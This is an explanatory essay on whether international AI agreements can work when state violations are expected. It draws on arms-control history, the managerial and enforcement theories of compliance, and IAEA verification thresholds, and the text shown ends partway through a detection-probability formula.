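# Whether AI agreements can work when violations are expected

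## What would it mean for an AI agreement to work despite violations?

An AI agreement is a commitment between states, binding or not, that limits how they develop or use artificial intelligence (AI) or requires them to be open about it. Researchers and governments have proposed many, from caps on the size of AI models to bans on weapons that choose their own targets, but states have concluded very few. A common objection is that someone will cheat. Outsiders see little of AI development because it takes place inside data centres and software, and being ahead may bring large advantages. A state that complied while a rival secretly broke the rules could end up worse off than with no agreement.

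Much the same objection applies to existing arms control. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) examines five international arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses, and reports a violation, or at least an accusation of bad faith, in every one. Iran ran a secret nuclear programme while it belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite the Biological Weapons Convention. Syria used chemical weapons while it was a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia stopped admitting inspectors under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States. Critics have also accused Russia of undermining the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, by blocking updates to the control lists.

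Wasil and colleagues looked specifically for violations, so five out of five doesn't show how often states break their promises. But governments learned of these violations and mostly kept the agreements. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. New START did end, though it did so by expiring on schedule in February 2026. Whether governments were foolish to keep these agreements, or the agreements were worth having even though some parties broke them, depends on what it means for an agreement to "work".

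### Violations, cheating and breakout

A violation is any conduct that breaks a commitment, whether deliberate or not. Cheating is a deliberate violation that the violator tries to hide. The Soviet Union cheated by running a secret biological weapons programme, which the world learned of from defectors. Russia, by contrast, openly halted on-site inspections under New START in August 2022. In February 2023 it announced that it was suspending its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine.

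In that case, the United States lost verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties comply. According to Wasil and colleagues, both governments said they would keep respecting the treaty's limits on warheads and delivery systems. Both may well have done so, but without inspections it became much harder for either to confirm that the other had.

Critics of AI agreements usually have in mind a violation called breakout, which means abandoning a restriction, openly or secretly, fast enough to gain a decisive advantage before others can respond. Most violations do not give the violator such an advantage. A laboratory that files a safety report two months late has violated a duty to report, and a state that turns away an inspector has done something more serious, but neither has gained a decisive lead by doing so. Critics who argue that an agreement is worthless because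 someone will cheat must therefore argue separately that the cheating would lead to breakout.

### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is how closely a party's conduct matches what it promised. Effectiveness is how much better the outcome is with the agreement, violations included, than it would have been without it. People often use compliance to measure effectiveness, but it can be a very bad measure.

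Suppose that, without an agreement, ten states would each train ten very large AI models next year, for a total of a hundred. Under an easy agreement, each state promises to train no more than twenty. All ten comply, and they still train a hundred models. Under a more demanding agreement, each state promises to train none, but two cheat and train five each. A fifth of the parties are in violation, yet the total falls to ten models.

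So the right test compares a world with the agreement and its expected violations to a world with no agreement. The two cheats in the example trained ten models, but they would have trained twenty without the agreement, so those ten should not count against it. But the useful models that honest states gave up, the expense and intrusion of inspections, and any false sense of security do count against it.

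The test can also come out negative, because the same number of violations can do more or less harm depending on the danger. If each model carries its own small risk of disaster, having ten models instead of a hundred removes most of the risk. But if the danger is that one state gets a powerful system while its rivals have none, the demanding agreement may have made things worse, since the two states that cheated are now the only ones with such models.

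In practice, an agreement's effectiveness is hard to judge because nobody can observe the world without the agreement. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification has undermined the effectiveness of the Biological Weapons Convention, and the violation they describe is the hidden Soviet programme. That programme is strong evidence about compliance. But judging effectiveness in the sense used here also requires estimating how many other states would have built biological weapons without the ban, which can't be done from the Soviet case.

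Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, describe how a coalition of states, frustrated by vetoes in the United Nations forum on conventional weapons, began separate talks in 2007 on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The talks had a two-year deadline and made decisions by vote. The resulting ban has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons openly. Since neither country had joined, their use does not violate the ban, and members could comply perfectly while other states kept using the weapons. Wan and colleagues argue that the ban still made a difference because using cluster munitions now damages a state's reputation in a way it did not before. They are right to compare the world with and without the rule, but they do not measure the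 damage or show that it changed anyone's conduct.

### Four kinds of restriction

What counts as a violation, and who could notice it, depends on what an AI agreement restricts. Proposals fall roughly into four kinds, and many combine several.

Proposals most often start with limits on training compute, the number of calculations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute is a measurable stand-in for capability because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that the level at which regulation would begin ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of ten thousand. Some proposals add higher tiers. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban training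 any model above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, allows models above 10²⁵ FLOP but classes them as posing systemic risk.

A violation here is a training run that exceeds the compute limit. A cheating party would leave the run undeclared, understate its size, or divide it among several sites so that no site looked large enough to break the limit. Advocates favour limiting compute because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. Compute is also a quantity, so the parties can at least agree on what counts as a violation. However, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, so a fixed limit restrains developers less each year even if everyone obeys it. One proposal in the review would have the parties revisit the limit at least annually, while another pair of researchers suggests doing so as often as every couple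 of months. Experts also disagree about whether to count compute used to improve or run a model after its main training. If an agreement left that out, a developer could shift its effort there and still comply.

Capability halts forbid AI systems that can do certain things, however little compute went into them. For instance, Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a ban on development above a threshold of "unacceptable risk" until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. One proposed treaty would halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. A developer violates such a halt by continuing past the forbidden point, which it might do by accident because capabilities are hard to predict before training.

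Proving the violation would be hard too. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in how testers phrase their questions can change a model's results considerably, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who has pointed out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. So a state accused on the basis of test results would nearly always have grounds to dispute the accusation.

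Limits on use restrict what people do with a model rather than the model itself, for example by requiring a human decision before a weapon strikes. A violation of that rule would happen inside a military command system, so an inspector who examined the chips or the model would learn little about it. Wan and colleagues point out that an army can repurpose a model built for logistics or surveillance to choose targets.

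A party can also obey a rule of this kind in form only. Wan and colleagues discuss the American missile that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Drawing on an investigation by the *Military Times*, they attribute the strike to an AI targeting platform that used outdated data, and to people who deferred to it under time pressure. If that account is right, humans were involved in the decision, so the strike would not have violated a rule that required only human involvement.

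Duties of disclosure and audit require developers or governments to report incidents, publish what they know about risks, or admit outside examiners. Some violations are obvious, as when a state turns an auditor away. Others, such as failing to report an incident, are not visible to someone reading the reports. Disclosure and audits also supply much of the evidence for judging the other kinds of restriction. Scholefield and colleagues recommend linking audits to restrictions in this way. Training above a compute threshold would trigger mandatory audits of the model, its security and the developer's management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks proved unacceptable.

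### What states have agreed by December 2026

No agreement now in force between the leading AI powers limits training compute or halts the development of a capability. So far there have been only talks and some promises of further talks. The White House Accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by companies, so it is not an AI agreement as the term is used here.

The United States and China announced in September 2026 that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments' statements match almost word for word, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI (ChinaTechNews.com staff, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI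 tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The summit that produced the announcement ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In mid-November the two countries were still developing the channel and also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

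Presidents Trump and Xi reached a second understanding when they met in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent's wording shifts within one sentence from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" (quoted in Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). A drone that picked out and destroyed a single truck on its own would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

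Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November by agreeing to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the legal status of the eventual text remains open. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that the conference produced no mandate for a treaty, and the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

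Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to conclude a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves the public good and is kept from bad actors. No other government has yet agreed to a text.

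### Which of these anyone could verify

Weak oversight is common in arms control. Wan and colleagues used a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University to sort 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has the right to enter and confirm what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, parties can raise concerns with one another but have no binding procedure. The lowest level has no oversight and is the largest group, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

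Wan and colleagues regard agreements without oversight as fragile. That is plausible, but their count covers only how states designed the agreements, so it cannot show that the 40 per cent without oversight were violated more or achieved less. It does show that states often sign agreements they have no way to check.

On this scale, the Shenzhen understanding belongs at the bottom. Neither government has described a procedure for checking it, and a strike that a human approved looks the same from outside as one that a machine launched alone. The incident channel amounts to consultation. Each government can tell whether the other holds meetings and answers messages, but the channel by itself doesn't reveal incidents that the other keeps quiet. The Geneva instrument has no content to verify yet, and because the convention works by consensus, any member can keep inspections out of it. Only the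 Manchester Compact aims for independent checks. These would apply to developers, and the British proposal does not specify who would check a government that built advanced AI itself.

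## Why do states break agreements, and how much obedience does a good agreement need?

Many arms control agreements give the parties no way to check on one another, so the governments that sign them must expect compliance for reasons other than fear of inspectors. In the 1990s, two groups of scholars disagreed about what those reasons are. Supporters of the managerial approach hold that most violations come from unclear rules, weak capacity or delay, and that openness, help and negotiation are the best response. Supporters of the enforcement approach argue that demanding agreements last only if violators expect to lose more than they gain. A government that took the managerial view could accept an AI agreement with weak penalties, while one that took the enforcement view would want to know how violators would be punished before it gave up anything important.

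### Why states might comply without anyone forcing them

Chayes and Chayes (1993), two American lawyers who had served in government, make the best-known managerial argument in *On Compliance*. They begin by conceding that nobody can measure how often states keep their promises. The legal scholar Louis Henkin had written that nearly every nation keeps nearly all its obligations nearly all the time, and others repeated the remark without offering any data. Such data would be hard to define. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey, Jordan or Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear whether that counts as two violations and three cases of compliance. Simmons (1998), in a review of the field called *Compliance with International Agreements*, likewise notes that nobody knows what denominator to use for a compliance rate.

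The rival view, that states keep promises only when it suits them, is no easier to test, because one can always find some interest that a state served by complying. Chayes and Chayes therefore take it as a working assumption that states generally tend to comply. They think this assumption is more useful than the rival view to people who write and run treaties.

Chayes and Chayes also think it plausible that states tend to comply with their agreements. Government time is scarce, so officials tend to follow an existing rule instead of working out again whether it still serves the state's interests, and an official who wants to break it has to persuade the others. States need not sign treaties that do not suit them, and negotiations give them years to find out whether a treaty does. Before the talks on protecting the ozone layer, for example, the US State Department cleared the American position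 with nine other agencies and councils. Chayes and Chayes add that governments feel a duty to keep their word. Diplomats would hardly argue so long over the wording of treaties if they thought it bound nobody.

Their main illustration of that duty is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. They argue that without the treaty, a Soviet defence system would have led the United States to take some limited countermeasure, whereas the same system built in breach of the treaty would have provoked a broad hostile reaction and damaged relations for years. That may well be right, but the example fits the enforcement approach just as well, because a Soviet planner with no respect for law would still have wanted to avoid such a reaction.

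### Violations without bad intentions

Chayes and Chayes believe that states seldom set out to defy a treaty, and that most apparent violations have more innocent origins.

One reason states break agreements is that the rules are ambiguous. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed most world trade before 1995, forbade import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese companies agreed to limit their own sales. The United States had imposed no quota, though the companies probably expected one if they refused. Chayes and Chayes leave open whether this broke the rules.

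States also break agreements because they lack the capacity to comply. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide has to change the conduct of power companies and drivers, which takes laws, inspectors and money, whereas any government can refrain from testing a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption, and most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to do so. Rich countries have this problem too. Iraq bought equipment for its secret nuclear programme from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose governments were presumably trying hard to control such exports.

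The last reason is time. Treaties often require social and economic changes that take years, so a state assessed halfway through can look worse than it is. Many treaties also start with easy requirements and become stricter. In 1985, states agreed only to cooperate on ozone research. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out.

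Chayes and Chayes treat these explanations like legal defences. If the other parties accept an explanation, the conduct is not strictly a violation.

George Downs, a political scientist and leading critic of the managerial approach, doubts that the excuses are so innocent. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) argues that negotiators often write vague clauses on purpose, because they want a deal but cannot agree on clear ones. More talks will not easily remove this ambiguity, since the underlying disagreement remains. Capacity is also partly a choice, as governments tend to find staff and money for oversight when a scandal frightens voters. And if the usual response to a violation is financial help, other states may conclude that complying is not urgent.

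Honest failures may still be common, but these objections show that a government can be responsible for a violation even when an unclear rule or an underfunded ministry led to it.

### How much compliance is enough?

Chayes and Chayes argue that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, enough to protect the interests the parties had in mind, rather than strict compliance from everyone. They compare this to American interstate highways, where drivers average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit and the police seem to accept it.

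Chayes and Chayes think politics sets that level. An economist might spend more on enforcement until the last dollar bought a dollar's worth of extra compliance, but they think this is hopeless in practice because nobody can quantify the cost of enforcement or the value of compliance. States that care about a treaty press for more compliance when they fear it is close to collapse, or when they want a higher standard than the other members do, as the Netherlands often has on European pollution. Campaign groups also press for more compliance, often where governments would rather not act.

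Chayes and Chayes find it only partly true that security treaties demand stricter compliance than others, even though a state that relies on a rival's promise about weapons has more to lose. American pressure in the 1970s did end programmes in South Korea and Taiwan to build plants that could have extracted plutonium. But they also describe how the ABM Treaty survived a serious breach. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union built one at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Siberia. Soviet officials maintained for years that it was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The United States tied progress on new arms agreements to the dispute, but it never seriously considered leaving the treaty.

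In 1989, members of the endangered species convention banned trade in ivory. The convention allowed any member to opt out, so Japan, a major buyer, could lawfully have kept importing. Japan gave in after the United States hinted at trade sanctions and other members threatened to move their next meeting away from Kyoto.

Chayes and Chayes explain the difference by how much each act would have damaged the basic bargain. One misplaced radar did not give the Soviet Union a national missile defence, so both sides still had what they wanted from the ABM Treaty. An ivory ban without Japan would have been close to worthless. By this reasoning, a security treaty can tolerate quite a few marginal violations, but not even one that would shift the military balance.

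NIPP (2026), the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group critical of arms control, offers a less flattering explanation of American patience. It argues that officials who hope negotiations will improve relations with a rival come to value the process more than what the agreements deliver. They then avoid confronting violators and keep complying themselves. This fits Krasnoyarsk rather badly, since American officials repeatedly objected to the radar and eventually got their way. But it exposes a weakness in the idea of acceptable compliance. If the acceptable level is whatever the parties will tolerate, a government tired of enforcing a treaty can call any level acceptable. The test of effectiveness, which compares the agreement with having none, is harder to manipulate.

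### The school orchestra

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom wrote what became the standard reply to the managerial approach, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They accept that states mostly comply and that punishment is rare, but deny that this shows how much enforcement a more ambitious treaty would need.

They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a neighbouring district that made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either place, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her own orchestras may have avoided embarrassment by switching to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

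States choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect the parties to keep breaking. This creates a selection problem, because the treaties that exist are not a fair sample of those that states could have signed. High compliance may therefore mean that states would keep any promise without the threat of punishment, or only that they make promises that are easy to keep. For example, Chayes and Chayes, who are on the managerial side, cite a survey of two hundred years of American foreign policy in which Robert Keohane found only forty interesting cases where an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. They take this as a sign that wilful violations are rare, but it could equally mean that the United States rarely promised anything it would later regret.

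A fair comparison of treaties has to account for their difficulty. Downs and colleagues measure this by depth of cooperation, which is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest estimating what states would have done from the situation when the treaty was signed or from the trend before then, and admit that both estimates are crude.

By this measure, they find many famous agreements shallow. The first American-Soviet agreement to limit nuclear missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those already under way. The second, in 1979, allowed the number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Even the Montreal Protocol, often called a triumph, may have mostly recorded cuts that polluters were already willing to make.

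Some arms agreements were deeper but still had no enforcement provisions. A 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, and START, signed in 1991, cut each side's strategic warheads by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count these against their theory, because the Soviet political system that had built up the weapons was disappearing. That is reasonable for START but less convincing for the 1987 treaty, which the Soviet Union signed four years before collapsing. Discounting cases that don't fit also makes a theory difficult to refute.

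Downs and two colleagues later tried a more systematic test, scoring fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed for depth and for the strength of their enforcement provisions. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named a sanction, fine or similar measure. The correlation between depth and enforcement was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. Agreements followed by the most change in behaviour also tended to have the strongest penalties. However, the depth scores measured all change since signing, some of which would have happened anyway. The correlation also does not prove that the penalties caused the change, because governments may write penalties into the agreements they take most seriously.

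Other evidence supports this. In the stronger quantitative studies, only trade and finance treaties have consistently had their intended effects. Enforcement is the only design feature that looks capable of making other kinds of treaties work better.

### What punishment can hold in place

Downs and colleagues use a model of tariffs to explain why deeper agreements should need more enforcement. Two countries each charge a 100 per cent tariff on the other's goods. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more by keeping its own tariff high while the other cut. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Because the countries deal with each other repeatedly, each can deter cheating by threatening to suspend the treaty for a number of periods if the other cheats, which would send tariffs back up.

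Whether the threat works depends on whether the treaty benefits a cheat would lose outweigh its gain from one period of cheating. Downs and colleagues discount later losses by a factor of 0.95 per period, so a loss one period from now counts for 95 per cent of the same loss today, and a loss two periods from now for about 90 per cent. With two periods of punishment, the cheat therefore loses about 1.85 times (0.95 + 0.9025) what the treaty is worth to it per period. With permanent punishment, it loses 19 times that per-period value (0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.95)).

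A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs only two periods of punishment to deter cheating. Larger cuts need longer punishments, and the largest cut that even permanent punishment can sustain is 37.19 per cent. Above that limit, cheating once gains a government more than nineteen times the treaty's benefit per period, so a calculating government would cheat even knowing it would lose the treaty for good.

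The limit exists because, as tariff cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. A country that is already charging its preferred tariff loses almost nothing by moving slightly away from it, so it has almost nothing to gain by cheating on a small cut. Each further cut hurts it more than the last. In the approximation that Downs and colleagues give in an appendix, doubling a small mutual cut roughly doubles the benefit but quadruples the temptation to cheat.

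The figure of 37.19 per cent comes from assumptions about tariffs and does not apply to missiles or computer chips. But other prisoners' dilemmas can also have agreements that would benefit everyone and that no available punishment can sustain. The model also implies that, to deter a violation, the punishment must make the violator lose at least as much as it expects to gain. That gain may be far more or far less than the harm the violation does to others.

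Punishment need not be written into the treaty. Downs counts anything that makes cheating less attractive, including a cancelled loan, exclusion from another agreement or a retaliatory violation. Simmons adds damage to reputation, which may make other states slower to deal with the violator. Lawyers in the managerial school tend to look for formal penalties, find few, and conclude that enforcement hardly matters. But a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, so the rarity of punishment doesn't show which side is right.

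### Were the worst violators confused?

Downs and colleagues think several of the best-known violations were deliberate. The managerial approach would have to explain them by ambiguity, incapacity or delay.

The first example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the warships of five powers. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons each, against a limit of 33,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20 per cent heavier than their governments had announced, and the Japanese battleship *Yamato* was 95 per cent heavier.

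A managerialist could answer some of this. The US Navy relied on a clause that allowed an extra 3,000 tons for protection against aircraft and submarines, which is the kind of dispute over wording that Chayes and Chayes describe. Japan began building the *Yamato* in 1937, after it had left the treaty. The treaty also stopped most battleship construction for over a decade, so it may have been worth having despite the cheating. But the cruisers are harder to explain this way, because a navy knows what its ships weigh and an unclear clause would not cause it to announce a false figure.

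The trade violations were more open. The European Community subsidised its oilseed producers, the United States restricted sugar imports, and Japan restricted imports of beef and citrus fruit. GATT's complaints procedure also covered measures that broke no specific rule, so not every dispute involved a violation. Still, Downs and colleagues point out that governments rarely claimed to be confused about the rules or unable to follow them. They were protecting politically influential domestic industries.

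The weak penalties that allowed this may have been deliberate too. Simmons summarises a model by Downs and Rocke in which governments cannot predict when a recession or an angry industry will make them want to break the rules. They therefore choose penalties high enough to discourage constant cheating but low enough to bear in an emergency. This makes the agreement less ambitious, because deep commitments are too risky when violators face little punishment. Governments may therefore treat imperfect compliance as acceptable partly because they expect to commit some violations themselves.

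Both schools cite the treaties against oil pollution from tankers as support for their view. From 1954 to 1978 these treaties limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require new tankers to have separate tanks to keep ballast water from mixing with oil. Compliance then came close to 100 per cent, even though the tanks were expensive.

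Chayes and Chayes see this as good management because the new rule was easy to check and physically prevented most of the pollution. Downs and colleagues emphasise that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Neither change would probably have worked as well alone. Port officials could not have detained ships for discharges that nobody saw, and owners would have had less reason to install costly tanks if no port had enforced the rule.

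These cases show that states do cheat deliberately when a rule blocks something they badly want, and a deep agreement has to operate under those conditions. The cases do not overturn the managerial account of everyday violations, such as late reports and missed targets, because Downs and colleagues picked them as counterexamples and do not present them as typical.

### Whom do states punish?

A third model, called punitivist, relies on penalties set out in the treaty, such as referring a violator to the UN Security Council. Several weapons treaties contain such provisions, and governments have used them selectively. In the best-documented incidents under the biological, chemical and nuclear weapons treaties, the response depended heavily on the scale of the violation and who was responsible.

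States followed the treaty's procedure when a violation was large, but when it was small they consulted and cooperated with the violator, whatever the treaty provided. In 1991, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency formally found Iraq in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In 2004, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had carried out undeclared experiments with small amounts of nuclear material. The board expressed serious concern but did not refer the matter to the Council.

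So the managerial approach describes fairly well how states respond to small violations, and the punitivist model describes how they respond to large ones. But the five permanent members of the Security Council, and to a large extent their allies, are practically immune from punishment, because each of them can veto it. Russia's vetoes on behalf of Syria are the clearest recent example. These conclusions rest on only a few incidents, and Iraq had just lost a war when the Council acted against it. The pattern is still plausible, because vetoes and alliances would produce it under almost any treaty.

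### Is an AI halt a deep agreement?

The 1990s scholars wrote about tariffs, radars and tankers, so applying their ideas to AI takes some judgement. An agreement's depth depends on what states would do without it. A ceiling on training compute like the one in Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would be very deep for any state whose companies already exceed it or intend to, while a duty to report incidents would be much shallower.

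A ban on superintelligence is harder to classify because its depth would change. While nobody knows how to build such a system, a ban on the finished product alone requires states to give up almost nothing, so they would comply even if they didn't respect the ban. As developers got closer, the same wording would require states to give up more and more. Several years of perfect compliance at the start would therefore not indicate whether states would comply later.

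An agreement's depth is also only a rough guide to how tempted states are to break it. Downs separates prisoners' dilemmas from coordination games, in which no party gains by breaking the agreement alone. One of his examples of a coordination game is a procedure for notifying other states of nuclear accidents. The incident channel that the United States and China are setting up looks similar, though either government might be tempted to keep an embarrassing incident quiet. New forums for cooperation often begin with agreements of this sort, or with statements of principle, because they are easy to keep. Keeping them would not show that the same governments would observe a halt.

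A halt could resemble different games, depending on what governments believe. If each expected that anyone who built superintelligence would lose control of it and suffer along with everyone else, none would have much reason to cheat. If each was willing to hold back provided the others did, the main problem would be reassurance, and verification might provide most of it. But if one government thought it could control the system and gain a decisive lead, the halt would be a prisoners' dilemma with an enormous temptation to cheat. Governments cannot directly observe each other's beliefs, which can change with a new leader or a technical advance. An agreement designed only for the first two cases would fail in the third.

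The reasons that Chayes and Chayes give for expecting compliance are also weaker for AI. Officials follow an established rule when circumstances stay much the same, but AI changes so fast that they may keep reconsidering whether to comply. A treaty may reflect its signatories' interests when they sign it but not two years later, when a new method has made cheating easier or more rewarding. A sense of obligation and fear of outrage over a broken promise might remain and have some effect, but neither kept the Soviet Union from building its radar.

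Managerial explanations would still explain many violations of AI agreements. Loose wording, as in the Shenzhen understanding, would lead to honest disputes about meaning. Governments would have to control private companies, as they do with pollution, and some would lack the expertise. A compute limit could become outdated before a slower state had written it into law. Treating every such failure as cheating would be foolish. But Chayes and Chayes accept that persuasion may not be enough for egregious violations, and a secret attempt at breakout would surely be egregious.

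Formal punishment would not fill the gap, because the United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions. The remaining threat is the one in the tariff model, that if one side cheats, the other will stop complying too. This threat may be much weaker for AI. The model assumes that the two countries expect to keep dealing with each other for a long time. If there were instead a one in ten chance each period that the contest would end for good, perhaps because someone had won it, the effective discount factor would fall from 0.95 to 0.855. A cheat facing endless punishment would then lose about 6 times the treaty's benefit per period, instead of 19 times. The model also assumes that the injured side responds after one period. A country that discovered a secret training programme only after two years could resume its own work at once and still be two years behind.

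Relying on goodwill therefore makes sense for shallow commitments, such as reporting and consultation, and for honest mistakes under deeper ones. A halt would also need credible consequences and a way to detect violations soon enough for those consequences to matter. Regimes that rely on goodwill need that information as much as those that rely on enforcement. Dai (2002) observes in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* that virtually every means of securing compliance depends on knowing something about who is complying.

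## How large a violation must inspectors be able to catch?

No verification system tries to catch every violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, an average of little more than two each (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). More inspections would cost more money, interrupt work and expose secrets, and governments resist all three. The American military complained that inspections interrupted its work, developing countries feared that new checks would use up money meant for technical assistance, and Japan wanted strict secrecy rules for inspectors (Baker, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, 2023).

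According to the foreword to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification, "Total certainty is unobtainable". The designers of a verification system therefore have to choose a detection threshold, meaning the smallest violation that the system will find within a stated time and with a stated probability.

### Two ways to set the threshold

American governments have judged verification by whether it is "effective", meaning that it would reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for the United States to respond and deny the violator any benefit. When each side openly keeps thousands of missiles, a few hidden ones would not matter much, so inspectors need not be able to find them. But they would have to find a programme to build hundreds before it was complete.

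The difficulty is deciding which violations are significant. US-Soviet treaties left this to the parties. According to UNIDIR (2019), the UN's disarmament research institute, each side collected its own data, judged the other's compliance for itself and raised any doubts in a joint consultative body. Those judgements were often political. *The Verification Issue*, a Cold War critique from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and gave missile-tracking radars as an example. But Chayes and Chayes thought the radar at Krasnoyarsk left the basic bargain intact. According to the foreword to Krass's book, such disputes often conceal a disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all.

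The IAEA uses fixed numbers instead. Its unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb components. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives these figures:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
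|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in irradiated reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Inspectors try to establish that nobody has removed a significant quantity from a facility, either suddenly or a little at a time. The conversion times determine how quickly they need to notice a removal. These times are deliberately pessimistic, since they assume the cheat has already built and tested everything else it needs. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's assumption that a cheat would plan the whole sequence to avoid discovery until it had at least one bomb.

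Even so, metal can be made into weapon components uncomfortably quickly. If a state took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection, it could have finished components about three weeks before the next one. The IAEA can keep inspectors almost continuously at plants that handle large amounts of such material, but other governments would still need time to react to the inspectors' reports.

The agency must also decide how likely detection should be. When inspectors check a sample of items, it commonly plans for a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of selecting a false one. The real chance of detection can be lower, because an instrument may fail to detect a false item. Outsiders also have trouble judging how well the agency meets its goals. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2017), an American think tank, complained that the agency still set goals for quantity and timeliness but no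 longer published the results in its annual report.

Chemical weapons inspectors use different quantities, and a limit on training compute would need its own. In each case, someone has to decide how much cheating would matter, how soon it would matter, and how likely inspectors must be to catch it.

### How likely must detection be to deter cheating?

A 20 per cent chance of detection sounds feeble, but it can be enough to deter a violation. Suppose a government gains *b* if it cheats and nobody notices, loses *c* if inspectors catch it, and gets zero if it complies. Let *p* be the probability that inspectors catch it. The expected gain from cheating is then

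(1 − *p*) × *b* − *p* × *c*.

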